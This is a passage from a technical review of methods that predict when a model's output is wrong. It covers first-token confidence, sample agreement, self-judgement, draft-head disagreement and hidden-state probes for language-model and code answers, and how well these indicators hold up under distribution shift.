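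The next table gives the AUROC of φ and two other scores on 1,000 questions from each of two collections. "Stated confidence" is the number from 0 to 100 that the model gave for how likely its answer was to be correct. "Agreement" is the share of ten sampled answers with the same meaning as the greedy answer.

| Questions | Model | Stated confidence | Agreement, ten samples | First token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
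| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 |
| **Average** | | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 |

The first token did better than agreement in all six rows, but the difference was statistically significant in only three. Gabriel and Wang therefore describe the two as matching. Agreement required eleven answers per question instead of one, plus a model to compare their meanings. Combining both scores raised the AUROC by only 0.021 over the first token alone, so the first token's probabilities already contained most of the information that the samples provided.

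Part of the first token's lead may come from its finer scale. Ten samples can give only 11 different agreement scores, which leaves many questions tied. Gabriel and Wang didn't test semantic entropy, which uses the sizes of all the groups rather than the size of just one.

The paper lists several limits. The test covered short English answers from memory, written by three small models, and a Qwen model marked them, which may have favoured the Qwen answers. The method requires token probabilities and isn't expected to catch false answers given with high confidence. With longer answers, uncertainty over how to begin the sentence can also lower the score. The first token of a worked mathematics solution probably reveals very little about the final number, so voting is still clearly useful there. However, agreement isn't dependable on every task with a checkable result, and a study of computer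 code found no consistent gain from it.

### Wrong answers that repeat

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that a different random seed could change them. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the right variant of a protein and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The term excludes errors that a model repeats because it learned something false or reasons badly in a systematic way. Farquhar and colleagues suspected that confabulations were a main category of error, because semantic entropy beat a trained probe that could in principle detect other kinds too.

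That inference is indirect, and more recent counts show that repeated errors are common. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, sorted wrong answers by whether the model had the necessary knowledge and whether it repeated the mistake. To test the knowledge separately, they removed the retrieved passage from trivia questions and compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. For mathematics problems, they removed the story and left only the sums. To test for repetition, they sampled six new answers to each original question.

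On TriviaQA and on ScientistQA, where the model chooses which of two scientists fits a description, they converted the knowledge test to a score between 0 and 1. They used these rules:

- **Wrong knowledge:** the score is below 0.25, so the model clearly prefers the wrong answer even in the separate test.
- **Missing knowledge:** the score is between 0.25 and 0.75.
- **Context distraction:** the score is above 0.75, but at least five of the six new answers to the original question are wrong.
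- **Unstable reasoning:** the score is above 0.75, and two to four of the six are wrong.

The model took the knowledge test six times for GSM8K and for DROP, a set of reading-comprehension questions that often require arithmetic. For these two datasets, wrong knowledge meant giving the same wrong answer at least five times.

| Share of wrong answers | ScientistQA | TriviaQA | GSM8K | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
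| Wrong knowledge | 5.4% | 47.6% | 7.2% | 8.6% |
| Missing knowledge | 43.0% | 37.4% | 21.0% | 24.0% |
| Context distraction | 34.7% | 11.2% | 47.1% | 57.0% |
| Unstable reasoning | 15.3% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 9.8% |
| Unclassified | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.7% | 0.6% |

Wrong knowledge and context distraction together account for 40% to 66% of the errors, which is only a rough estimate of how many errors are stable. Only context distraction requires repeated mistakes on the original question, and even its rule doesn't check that the wrong answers are the same. On ScientistQA and TriviaQA, the label "wrong knowledge" depends on the separate test alone. A model with such a strong preference will probably repeat its mistake, but the rule doesn't check whether it does. Some errors from missing knowledge may also repeat. The knowledge tests differ between the four collections, so the percentages aren't strictly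 comparable across them.

In the same study, semantic entropy on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had AUROCs of 0.528 on ScientistQA, 0.503 on GSM8K, 0.708 on TriviaQA and 0.752 on DROP. Stable errors alone can't explain this pattern, since DROP had the largest share of context distraction and the best score. On GSM8K, another sampling method, SelfCheckGPT, reached 0.790 by measuring how often 20 samples contradicted each sentence of the answer, so the samples did contain a useful signal. Semantic entropy may have missed it because worked solutions rarely imply each other in full, which puts nearly every solution in its own group whether or not the final numbers match.

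Agreement is even weaker evidence when the answers share part of their text. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) examined rules for cutting a model's reasoning short based on trial answers taken after each step. When three trial answers in a row first matched, the answer was wrong in 64% of cases, averaged over five models and five sets of problems. All three answers depend on the same earlier reasoning, so an early mistake affects them all. The error rate for finished answers should be lower, because the model might have corrected some of these mistakes if it had continued.

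### Asking the model in another way

Asking a model the same question again doesn't remove the cause of a stable error, but giving it a different task may. For example, an engineer can ask the model to judge an answer it has just produced and treat a rejection as a conflict between the two tasks.

Farquhar and colleagues tested a version of this called P(True). They showed the model its sampled answers, then its most probable answer, and asked whether the most probable answer was true. The prompt also contained up to 20 examples labelled with the right verdict. P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, well below the 0.790 for semantic entropy, even though it used the same samples and had the labelled examples as well. Gabriel and Wang's stated confidence, another form of self-judgement, had an average AUROC of 0.700, with a range from 0.614 to 0.782. It was the best score for Qwen on TriviaQA but the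 worst for both other models on PopQA, so an engineer would have to test it on the particular model. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may work better on today's models, which are much larger than the largest one tested (70 billion parameters).

Producing an answer and judging it depend on the same stored facts. A model that has learned that the bridge opened in 1923 will probably write that date and then judge it correct. Lu's conflicting pairs included many such cases, in which the model judged its own wrong answer to be correct.

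Asking the same question in another form has a similar limit. The two answers should conflict when an error comes from context distraction, because by definition the model favours the right answer in the separate test and the wrong one in the original question. If the error comes from wrong knowledge, the model favours the wrong answer both times, so the answers should agree. According to the counts in the table, comparing answers given with and without the passage could at best expose the roughly one in nine TriviaQA errors caused by context distraction, while nearly half of the errors would stay hidden. Most of the separate tests also used information from the right answer, so a deployed system would need other ways to rephrase a question.

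Tong and colleagues built a detector that removes phrases from the question. In one example, the question was which musician, Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart, recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the All-Stars. The model wrongly answered Clapton, who was associated with the All-Stars. The record label fits both musicians, but may be more strongly linked to Clapton in the training data. If a misleading phrase like this causes the error, removing it can shift the model towards the right answer. When the original answer is right, removing the phrase that supports it tends to leave the model without a clear answer.

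The detector measures how removing each phrase changes the model's preference between its answer and an alternative. It then removes an influential phrase, repeats the measurements on the rest of the question, and passes the results to a trained classifier. Its AUROC for the Llama model was 0.794 on all of ScientistQA and 0.910 on questions where the model was known to have the relevant knowledge.

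Comparing these figures with semantic entropy's 0.528 is unfair because the detector was trained on labelled right and wrong answers and also used hidden states. Tong and colleagues ran a better comparison, training classifiers on hidden states with and without the changes caused by removing phrases from the question. On ScientistQA, adding those changes raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.910 for Llama and from 0.762 to 0.853 for Qwen. They helped more on new subjects (athletes, musicians and buildings), where the AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.896 for Llama and from 0.627 to 0.829 for Qwen. The altered questions therefore add information, but the method needs an alternative answer to compare against, and for open-ended questions another language model has to generate one.

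### Heads that predict several tokens ahead

Some language models have auxiliary heads that could provide a check on the main output without asking the model extra questions. The main head predicts the next token, and each additional head uses the same backbone to predict a token further ahead. Developers use these multi-token prediction heads to speed up text generation through speculative decoding, in which the extra heads draft several tokens and the main head checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts.

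The check already measures disagreement. If the main head gives token y a probability of p(y) and the draft head gives it q(y), the standard rule accepts a drafted token y with probability min(1, p(y)/q(y)). As *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026) sets out, the overall chance of acceptance is

Σ min(p(y), q(y)) = 1 − d(p, q)

where d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions with no token in common. Suppose the main head gives 1932, 1923 and 1930 probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the draft head gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The chance of acceptance is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and the disagreement is 0.3. A system could average this disagreement over the tokens of an answer and use it as an error score.

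Disagreement between a draft head and the main head is probably not a reliable sign of error, because the draft head has to predict a later token without knowing the tokens in between. Suppose a sentence about a bridge could continue with "New York" or "Los Angeles", each with a probability of 0.5. A perfect head predicting two tokens ahead would give "York" a probability of 0.5. Once the model has written "New", the main head gives "York" a probability of nearly 1. The two heads differ by about 0.5 even though neither has made a mistake. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) measured this effect on mathematics problems and found that predictions became less certain the further ahead a head predicted.

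A draft head's low confidence also doesn't show that the main model is uncertain. *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess* (2026) studied EAGLE-3.1, a small drafter that reuses the main model's features, on Llama-3.1-8B. The main model accepted 95.6% of the tokens to which the drafter gave a probability of at least 0.9, and about 7% of those in the lowest confidence band, so the drafter's confidence predicted rejection well. But that confidence was equally low where the main model was confident in the next token and where several tokens were plausible.

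Acceptance also depends heavily on the task. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model accepted 55.2% of drafted tokens on GSM8K and 12.7% when deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A single alarm threshold for both tasks would mostly detect which task the model was doing. Improving the extra heads may also weaken the signal, since developers want drafts that the main head accepts. The training method in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) brings the extra heads' predictions closer to the main head's, which speeds up text generation but leaves less disagreement to measure.

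Agreement doesn't guarantee a right answer either. *Entropy-Aware Token Rejection for Improving Speculative Decoding* (2025) points out that a draft model and a main model can favour the same tokens while both are very uncertain. Its method then rejects the drafted token and samples again from the main model, which often gave better results than using the main model alone.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether disagreement between multi-token heads and the main head predicts wrong answers. The closest work compares separate models. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) proposes scoring a coding agent's output by how improbable each token is under a smaller draft model, which works even when the agent's own probabilities are hidden. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) judges how reliable a line of reasoning is by counting the tokens at which two models'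 predictions differ by more than a set amount.

Chen, Wang and Hu (2026), in *SFAD*, also correct the output when predictions conflict. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter draft model to follow the passages in its prompt, and compared its predictions with those of a 14-billion-parameter model. When the two differ strongly and the small model is confident, the system shifts the large model's probabilities towards the small model's choice. On one set of long answers, this raised a score for faithfulness to the passages from 59.7 to 90.9. The result shows that the correction helps, but not how accurately the conflict identifies errors, because the small model's special training also contributes to the score.

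SFAD depends on differences in what separate models learn. Multi-token heads share a backbone, so if its features encode 1923 as the bridge's opening year, every head is likely to predict it. Disagreement between the heads might still show that no single date is strongly predicted before the model writes one, much as low first-token confidence does. It would therefore have to indicate errors better than the main head's own uncertainty at the same tokens. Acceptance varies so much between tasks that a fair comparison would treat each task separately.

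## Where the link between the errors breaks under distribution shift

How often a main head accepts drafted tokens depends on the task, and every other error indicator also depends on its inputs. Engineers fit an indicator on one set of inputs and use it on another, and any difference between the two sets is a distribution shift. A shift can change the main output's errors, the indicator's scores, or both, and the indicator stays useful only if the errors and scores change together.

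### What a shift can do to each error

The link holds best when a shift damages the backbone's features. In Klingner and colleagues' experiments, noise on street images worsened both the depth and segmentation outputs, so a rise in depth error was good evidence of a rise in segmentation error.

A shift can also make the main task harder while the auxiliary task stays easy. Suppose a classifier that tells cats from dogs has never seen a hairless cat. It may call one a dog, but the rotation head only needs to tell which way the legs point, so the head's accuracy stays high and gives no sign of the error. This may be why the rotation method detected less than half of the drop in accuracy on newly collected photographs.

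The opposite mistake happens when the shift makes the auxiliary task meaningless. A fruit classifier trained on pictures of shop shelves might work just as well above a conveyor belt, but pictures taken from straight above have no upright orientation. The rotation head would do no better than chance, and the fitted line would wrongly predict a collapse in classification accuracy.

The right answer can change while the input stays the same. If someone asks a language model who the mayor of Pittsburgh is the day before a new mayor takes office and again the day after, the model computes the same activations and token probabilities both times. Its answer goes from right to wrong, but any score computed from the question and the model stays the same.

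AlphaFold's confidence head can fail in a similar way. Changing one amino acid can stop a protein from folding, yet the altered sequence is almost identical to the original. AlphaFold may therefore predict the original shape, and the head may give that shape a high confidence score (pLDDT) because its input features are nearly the same as for the original sequence. The head was trained on proteins whose structures researchers had solved, so it had few examples of sequences that don't fold. AlphaFold's developers don't expect it to output an unfolded structure for a sequence with a destabilising mutation. A high pLDDT is thus poor evidence that an altered or invented sequence would fold.

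Finally, a learned error head can receive activations unlike any in its training data. Suppose a linear probe gives a weight of 2 to a number in the hidden state that was always close to 0 in the English training answers. Training barely constrained this weight because it made no difference to the scores for those answers. If the number is 3 for every Arabic answer, each error score rises by 6 and all the answers are flagged, although their ranking is unchanged. If the number varies between Arabic answers for reasons unrelated to correctness, the ranking also gets worse.

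How to repair the link depends on why it broke. Developers can retrain an error head on labelled examples from the new setting, and they can replace an auxiliary task that has become meaningless with a different one. If the right answers have changed, only new information about those answers will help.

### Why no indicator works for every shift

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove that this limit is general. Even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source data and the unlabelled new inputs, an engineer can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new inputs only if this knowledge determines how probable each label is for each new input.

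If two different sets of labels both fit everything the engineer knows, some classifier has a different accuracy under each set. A method without access to the new labels gets the same data in both cases, so it must give the same accuracy estimate, which is wrong in at least one of them.

The difference can be large. In a hypothetical clinic, a classifier calls every dark mole malignant and every pale one harmless. It is right on 800 of 1,000 labelled pictures, half of which show malignant moles. The next 1,000 pictures are unlabelled and show 360 dark moles and 640 pale ones. The table gives two explanations that fit these counts.

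| | Dark moles | Pale moles | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | 450 malignant, 150 harmless | 50 malignant, 350 harmless | 800 |
| New pictures, if a dark mole is as likely to be malignant as before | 270 malignant, 90 harmless | 80 malignant, 560 harmless | 830 |
| New pictures, if malignant moles are rarer but look the same as before | 90 malignant, 270 harmless | 10 malignant, 630 harmless | 720 |

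The classifier's accuracy has either risen to 83% or fallen to 72%, and we can't tell which from the pictures. A rotation head wouldn't help, because computing the rotation label requires no information about cancer. An extra sensor might narrow the possibilities, but only if its readings still have the same relationship to the right answers as before.

The engineer can solve the problem by assuming covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but each input keeps the same probability of each label. The first explanation is an example. Under this assumption, the engineer can reweight the labelled pictures to match the new mix. Dark moles get a weight of 360/600 = 0.6 and pale ones 640/400 = 1.6, so the expected number of right answers is 0.6 × 450 + 1.6 × 350 = 830. Reweighting also requires every kind of new input to appear in the labelled data, so it doesn't work for the hairless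 cat.

The second explanation is an example of label shift, in which the mix of labels changes but each class looks the same as before. In the labelled pictures, 90% of malignant moles and 30% of harmless ones were dark. If m is the malignant share of the new pictures, 0.9m + 0.3(1 − m) = 0.36, so m is 10%. Weighting malignant moles by 0.2 and harmless ones by 1.8 gives 0.2 × 450 + 1.8 × 350 = 720. Garg and colleagues point out that no method is right for both kinds of shift, even if we know that the shift is one of the two.

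Despite the theorem, a method can still work well on the shifts people usually meet. Garg and colleagues propose one that needs no auxiliary head. On labelled source data, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of answers below it equals the classifier's error rate. On new data, they estimate the error rate as the share of answers below that threshold. The next table gives the average error of the estimates, in percentage points, for classifiers they had first calibrated on source data. "Disagreement" is Jiang and colleagues' comparison of two training runs.

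| Test data | Average confidence | Disagreement | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected photographs | 6.9 | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Digits from other collections | 14.8 | 24.4 | 3.5 |
| Living things, familiar subtypes | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, familiar subtypes | 16.1 | 16.6 | 10.3 |
| Objects, new subtypes | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

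The threshold did best in every row, but all three methods did much worse on new subtypes of the classes, such as a breed missing from training. For one of these collections, Garg and colleagues used shifted images of familiar subtypes to fit a line that predicts accuracy from a score based on the drop in average confidence. On new subtypes, the line only reduced the average error from 24.4 points to 13.3, while the threshold method's error was 10.2 without a fitted line. Rotation estimates also depend on a line fitted to degraded copies of familiar images, so they probably have the same weakness.

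### When adapting to the auxiliary task hurts the main one

Test-time training responds to a shift by adjusting the backbone to reduce the auxiliary head's error. *TTT++* (Liu, Kothari and colleagues, 2021) shows how this can itself break the link between the errors. In its example, the main head sorts points by colour and the auxiliary head sorts them by shape, and both do well in training. A large shift moves the features away from where they were in training, and both heads start making mistakes. Adjusting the backbone to separate the shapes again lowers the auxiliary error, but it can raise the main error by mixing up the colours further, because the auxiliary loss doesn't depend on colour.

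How bad this can get depends on how much the auxiliary label reveals about the main one. Liu and colleagues consider an extreme case in which long adaptation has left the features with no information about the main label beyond what the auxiliary label provides. The main head's accuracy is then

Σ P(s) Σ P(m | s)²

where s runs over the auxiliary labels and m over the main ones. The square appears because, for a given auxiliary label, the main head picks class m with probability P(m | s) and the true class is independently m with the same probability.

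Suppose that the main and auxiliary tasks each have two classes, and that the auxiliary label predicts the main one 90% of the time. If the backbone adapts completely to the auxiliary task, accuracy on the main task is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. This falls to 68% if the auxiliary label predicts the main one only 80% of the time, and to 50%, the same as guessing, if the two are unrelated. When a program rotates photographs at random, the rotation label is unrelated to the class. With ten equally common classes, a backbone that had adapted completely to rotation would therefore be 10% accurate, which is no better than guessing. In practice, adaptation usually stops well before this point, and Sun and colleagues found that it helped on corrupted photographs.

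Liu and colleagues also prove a worst-case bound for features that need not have lost all other information about the main label:

accuracy ≥ Σ P(s) max{0, 2(max P(m | s) − 0.5)}

For two-class tasks, the guaranteed accuracy is 80% when the auxiliary label predicts the main one 90% of the time, and 60% when it predicts it 80% of the time. There is no guarantee when the two labels are unrelated. Both results assume that the features have the same distribution as in training, overall and for each auxiliary label.

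To bring real features closer to that assumption, their method stores the mean and covariance of the training features and penalises the backbone during adaptation if those of the new features differ. They also replace rotation with a contrastive task, which they expect to be more closely related to recognising objects. In 150 versions of a toy problem with two interlocking crescents of points, their method outperformed ordinary test-time training most when the shift was large.

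The theorems also assume that each label is as common in the new data as in training, which often isn't true in medicine. *Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025), which applies the approach to patients from several hospitals, allows for changes in both the inputs and the labels. If a much larger share of patients need ventilation at one hospital than at another, matching the two hospitals' average features could hide a real difference between them.

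Adapting the model on the auxiliary task also makes the auxiliary error a weaker indicator of error in the main output, because adaptation directly lowers the auxiliary error. An engineer who wants to adapt the model and still use this indicator should record the auxiliary error before the first adaptation step.

### Predicting whether a program is right, and whether the model's verdict is

Code is good for testing language-model indicators under shift, because running a program's tests shows whether it works, without a human or another model having to judge it. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. They then asked each model whether each of its own programs was correct, allowing only "yes" or "no".

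An indicator could therefore predict either whether the program is right or whether the model's verdict on it is right. If the model rejects a broken program, the program is wrong but the verdict is right. The verdicts were often wrong. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the share of working programs accepted and the share of broken ones rejected, was between 57% and 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

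Campos and colleagues compared six indicators, none of which runs the program:

- **Confidence** is the model's probability for "yes" when the target is the program, and for the answer it gave when the target is the verdict.
- **The full probe** is a linear classifier on the hidden state from which the model produces its verdict.
- **LAT** (linear artificial tomography) takes pairs of working and broken programs for the same problem and finds the main direction in which their hidden states differ. It predicts only whether the program is right.
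- **The value probe** is a linear classifier on just six numbers computed from the hidden state, chosen because they control the verdict.
- **Counterfactual simulation** copies those six numbers into the model's processing of 16 other programs and measures how consistently the verdicts on those programs change to match.
- **EigenScore** measures how much the hidden states of several programs for one problem differ. It gives one score per problem, so it can't rank programs for the same problem.

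The researchers found the six numbers by searching for a causally located subspace, which here means a small part of the hidden state that they could swap between two programs to make the verdicts swap too. Earlier work on questions in ordinary language had found that indicators based on such subspaces held up well under distribution shift.

The researchers tested shifts between two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (algorithmic puzzles) and BigCodeBench (practical tasks that use software libraries), and between Python, C++ and Java versions of the same puzzles. No problem appeared in both the training and test data, even in a different language. The next table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the verdict was right. Arrows point from the training data to the test data, and the last two columns are averages over languages.

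| Model and indicator | Library → library | Puzzle → library | Puzzle → puzzle | Library → puzzle | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence | 0.555 | 0.552 | 0.672 | 0.669 | 0.644 | 0.643 |
| Qwen, full probe | 0.639 | 0.480 | 0.699 | 0.516 | 0.761 | 0.668 |
| Qwen, simulation | 0.560 | 0.453 | 0.692 | 0.680 | 0.759 | 0.728 |
| Qwen, value probe | 0.579 | 0.485 | 0.740 | 0.695 | 0.758 | 0.728 |
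| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.597 | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.544 | 0.542 | 0.536 |
| gpt-oss, full probe | 0.507 | 0.478 | 0.829 | 0.476 | 0.774 | 0.668 |
| gpt-oss, simulation | 0.601 | 0.572 | 0.779 | 0.556 | 0.808 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.600 | 0.599 | 0.695 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

For Qwen, the causal subspace made the indicator more robust to a new language. The full probe's AUROC fell by 0.093, and the value probe's by only about 0.03. The value probe beat the best non-causal indicator for each pair of languages by 0.042 on average (95% confidence interval 0.021 to 0.063). Probes on randomly chosen six-number subspaces scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the value probe's small size doesn't explain its advantage. Simulation, which takes 16 extra runs of the model per program, did no better than reading the six numbers.

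For gpt-oss, neither causal method was significantly better than the best non-causal one. In some of its layers, swapping the six numbers changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. In those layers, the value probe still scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than with random subspaces. A part of the hidden state can therefore control a model's verdict without showing whether the verdict is right. This fits Lu's finding that probes may follow the model's self-judgement.

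No indicator of verdict correctness transferred reliably between the puzzles and the library tasks. For Qwen, all three trained indicators fell below 0.5 when transferred from the puzzles to the library tasks.

Predicting whether the program itself was right gave higher scores:

| Model and indicator | Library → library | Puzzle → library | Puzzle → puzzle | Library → puzzle | Same language | New language |
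|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, confidence | 0.648 | 0.650 | 0.815 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen, full probe | 0.688 | 0.656 | 0.844 | 0.697 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
| Qwen, LAT | 0.590 | 0.580 | 0.844 | 0.731 | 0.807 | 0.799 |
| Qwen, simulation | 0.635 | 0.644 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.848 | 0.806 |
| Qwen, value probe | 0.664 | 0.642 | 0.838 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.646 | 0.648 | 0.723 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
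| gpt-oss, full probe | 0.649 | 0.575 | 0.793 | 0.690 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, LAT | 0.608 | 0.618 | 0.767 | 0.676 | 0.760 | 0.666 |
| gpt-oss, simulation | 0.652 | 0.647 | 0.780 | 0.724 | 0.820 | 0.710 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.652 | 0.638 | 0.803 | 0.712 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Campos and colleagues correctly conclude that indicators of program correctness transfer between the two sets of problems, but the trained indicators were barely better than confidence, which needs no labelled programs. After either change of problem set, the best trained indicator beat confidence by at most 0.006, which is less than the 0.02 by which a score could change when the same experiment was repeated on another machine. In a new language, Qwen's best indicators stayed about 0.05 ahead of confidence, but no trained indicator for gpt-oss was significantly better.

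Much of the transfer came from recognising hard problems, which can raise the AUROC without detecting any bugs. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs for the same problem, every method's AUROC in a new language was between 0.58 and 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 over all programs. In a familiar language, a probe trained on Qwen's hidden state before it had written any code had an AUROC of 0.891, compared with 0.886 for the probe with access to the finished program. For gpt-oss, the corresponding AUROCs were 0.720 and 0.851, so the program itself mattered more.

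These indicators can therefore help decide which problems need testing, but they are weak at choosing the best of several programs for one problem. EigenScore was unreliable even for finding hard problems. On the puzzles, its AUROC for predicting whether at least half of Qwen's programs worked was 0.504, compared with 0.877 for average confidence. For Qwen, it did better on library tasks (0.658), but for gpt-oss it did better on puzzles and was close to chance on library tasks.

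One limitation is that gpt-oss, a reasoning model, had to give its verdict without reasoning. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it reason first raised the AUROC of its confidence from 0.68 to 0.73 and typically used about 1,100 extra tokens per program. The trained indicators for gpt-oss still scored higher in a familiar language, with AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.86.

### Planted bugs and real mistakes

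Indicators might fail on new code because they learn superficial features, such as variable names, that happen to correlate with errors. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*. They computed a direction between the hidden states of correct and incorrect programs, then used it to pick the correct program out of four, a task where guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

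Accuracy on BigCodeBench's library tasks depended heavily on the source of the training programs. Averaged over many ways of building the direction, it was 52% with programs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with programs from another collection of coding problems, and 22%, slightly below chance, with problems invented by a language model. On HumanEval, a set of simpler problems, accuracy fell less, from 50% to 43% and 42%.

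Ribeiro and colleagues then tried training the direction on cleaner examples. They took correct programs and planted one small bug in each, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus, so that the right and wrong versions differed only in the bug. On BigCodeBench, a direction trained on these pairs was right 83.3% of the time on new planted bugs. When used to choose among programs that models had written independently, it was right 19.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for a direction trained on models' own failed attempts.

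Superficial features don't seem to explain this failure. In another version, a language model rewrote the buggy programs, for example by renaming variables, so that they still failed in the same way. Training with the rewritten programs changed the two accuracies only from 83.3% to 81.7% and from 19.6% to 19.0%. The failure more likely occurs because a damaged copy of a correct program differs from a failed attempt in its whole algorithm and structure. This supports training error heads on the model's own mistakes instead of invented ones.

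Some of the loss came from using the layer that best separated planted bugs, which wasn't the best one for real attempts. Using a few labelled BigCodeBench tasks to choose the layer raised accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%. A small labelled sample from the new setting can therefore help even without retraining, though here most of the gap remained.

### New wording, languages and subjects

Earlier research on ordinary language found similar problems. Orgad, Toker and colleagues reported in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) that probes trained to detect errors often fail on other datasets, although they may transfer between tasks that need similar skills. When a probe fails to transfer, the new activations may still separate true from false, but in a direction the probe hasn't learned, or they may no longer separate the two at all.

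In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) isolated the second cause by altering true and false statements with typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order or translation, then training and testing new probes on each kind of altered text. If a new probe still did worse, the old probe's weights couldn't explain the drop.

On simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, probes on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had an AUROC of at least 0.96 when the statements were in their original form. The AUROC fell as the wording became less familiar, measured by the model's perplexity. It fell for linear probes, for small-network probes, and when the researchers asked the model itself whether a statement was true. Being larger didn't make a model more robust. Of ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, the largest had the steepest decline with the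 small-network probe, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model had almost none. The decline was about the same for questions that the model answered correctly in their original form as for the full set.

Earlier researchers had found that trained probes failed on negated statements, such as "Paris is not in France". Haller and colleagues found that a probe retrained on negated statements worked as well as before, so the activations still contained the information and the original probe had learned the wrong way to extract it. Retraining on newly labelled examples can fix that kind of failure, but it can't restore information that typing errors have removed from the activations. However, these tests made artificial changes to ready-made statements, and a probe may lose less accuracy on answers that a model writes in its usual wording.

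A change of language can have either effect. Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026), in *CrossHallu*, trained small networks to detect wrong answers from the hidden states, attention and token probabilities of six models. They used questions about common misconceptions, in English and in Arabic translation, and a separate set of Arabic questions called HalluScore. When the language changed, they rescaled each language's features separately, because token probabilities tend to be lower in Arabic. This corrects shifts that affect every answer alike, and needs a batch of unlabelled answers in the new language. The table gives AUROCs, with arrows from training data to test data.

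| Model | Arabic → Arabic | English → Arabic | HalluScore → HalluScore | Arabic → HalluScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM-7B | 0.647 | 0.507 | 0.636 | 0.545 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.789 | 0.433 | 0.632 | 0.657 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.776 | 0.780 | 0.570 | 0.718 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.691 | 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.706 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.706 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.760 | 0.734 | 0.798 | 0.865 |

A detector trained on English worked as well on Arabic as one trained on Arabic when the model was Phi-4-mini, but it did worse than guessing when the model was SILMA, which specialises in Arabic. Alansari and colleagues suggest that multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly, which fits the strong results for Phi-4-mini and Aya.

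Four of the six detectors did better on HalluScore after training on the other Arabic questions than after training on HalluScore itself. But the HalluScore test contained few right answers. Phi-4-mini's other scores are consistent with only nine right answers out of 206, so its rise from 0.570 to 0.718 could easily be chance.

*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that detectors can keep working when the dataset changes. Its method computes how a language model's weights would change in one training step that made a given answer more probable. In the paper's tests, wrong answers tended to need changes that were less aligned with the existing weights, and a small network learned to recognise this pattern. The method requires a backward pass through the model for every answer, which takes more computation than reading a hidden state.

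Zhang and colleagues trained the detector on one of four question-answering datasets and tested it on all four. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong answers flagged and the share of right answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. Their published averages include the dataset used for training, which makes transfer look better than it was. With that dataset excluded, detectors trained on HaluEval averaged between 0.75 and 0.88 on the other three, depending on the language model. HARP, a rival method that uses hidden states, averaged between 0.56 and 0.81.

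The advantage wasn't consistent. When both methods were trained on SQuAD with a Qwen model, HARP averaged 0.91 on the other datasets and AURORA 0.86, so hidden states can also support good transfer. With a Llama model, an AURORA detector trained on HotpotQA scored 0.97 on TriviaQA but only 0.56 on HaluEval. HotpotQA and TriviaQA both consist of questions with short factual answers, so this difference fits Orgad and colleagues' finding that detectors transfer best between tasks that need similar skills.

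## Testing an indicator and running it as a monitor

If a detector scores 0.97 on one set of questions and 0.56 on another, testing it on only one set will make it look either excellent or useless. Even a high score may be worth little if a simpler method does just as well, or if the detector still misses too many errors once its alarm threshold is set. Engineers can find most of these problems before deploying an indicator.

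### Comparing the indicator with simpler predictors

The obvious baseline is the main output's own confidence, such as a classifier's top probability or the average token probability of a language model's answer. It takes almost no extra computation, and trained heads have often failed to outperform it.

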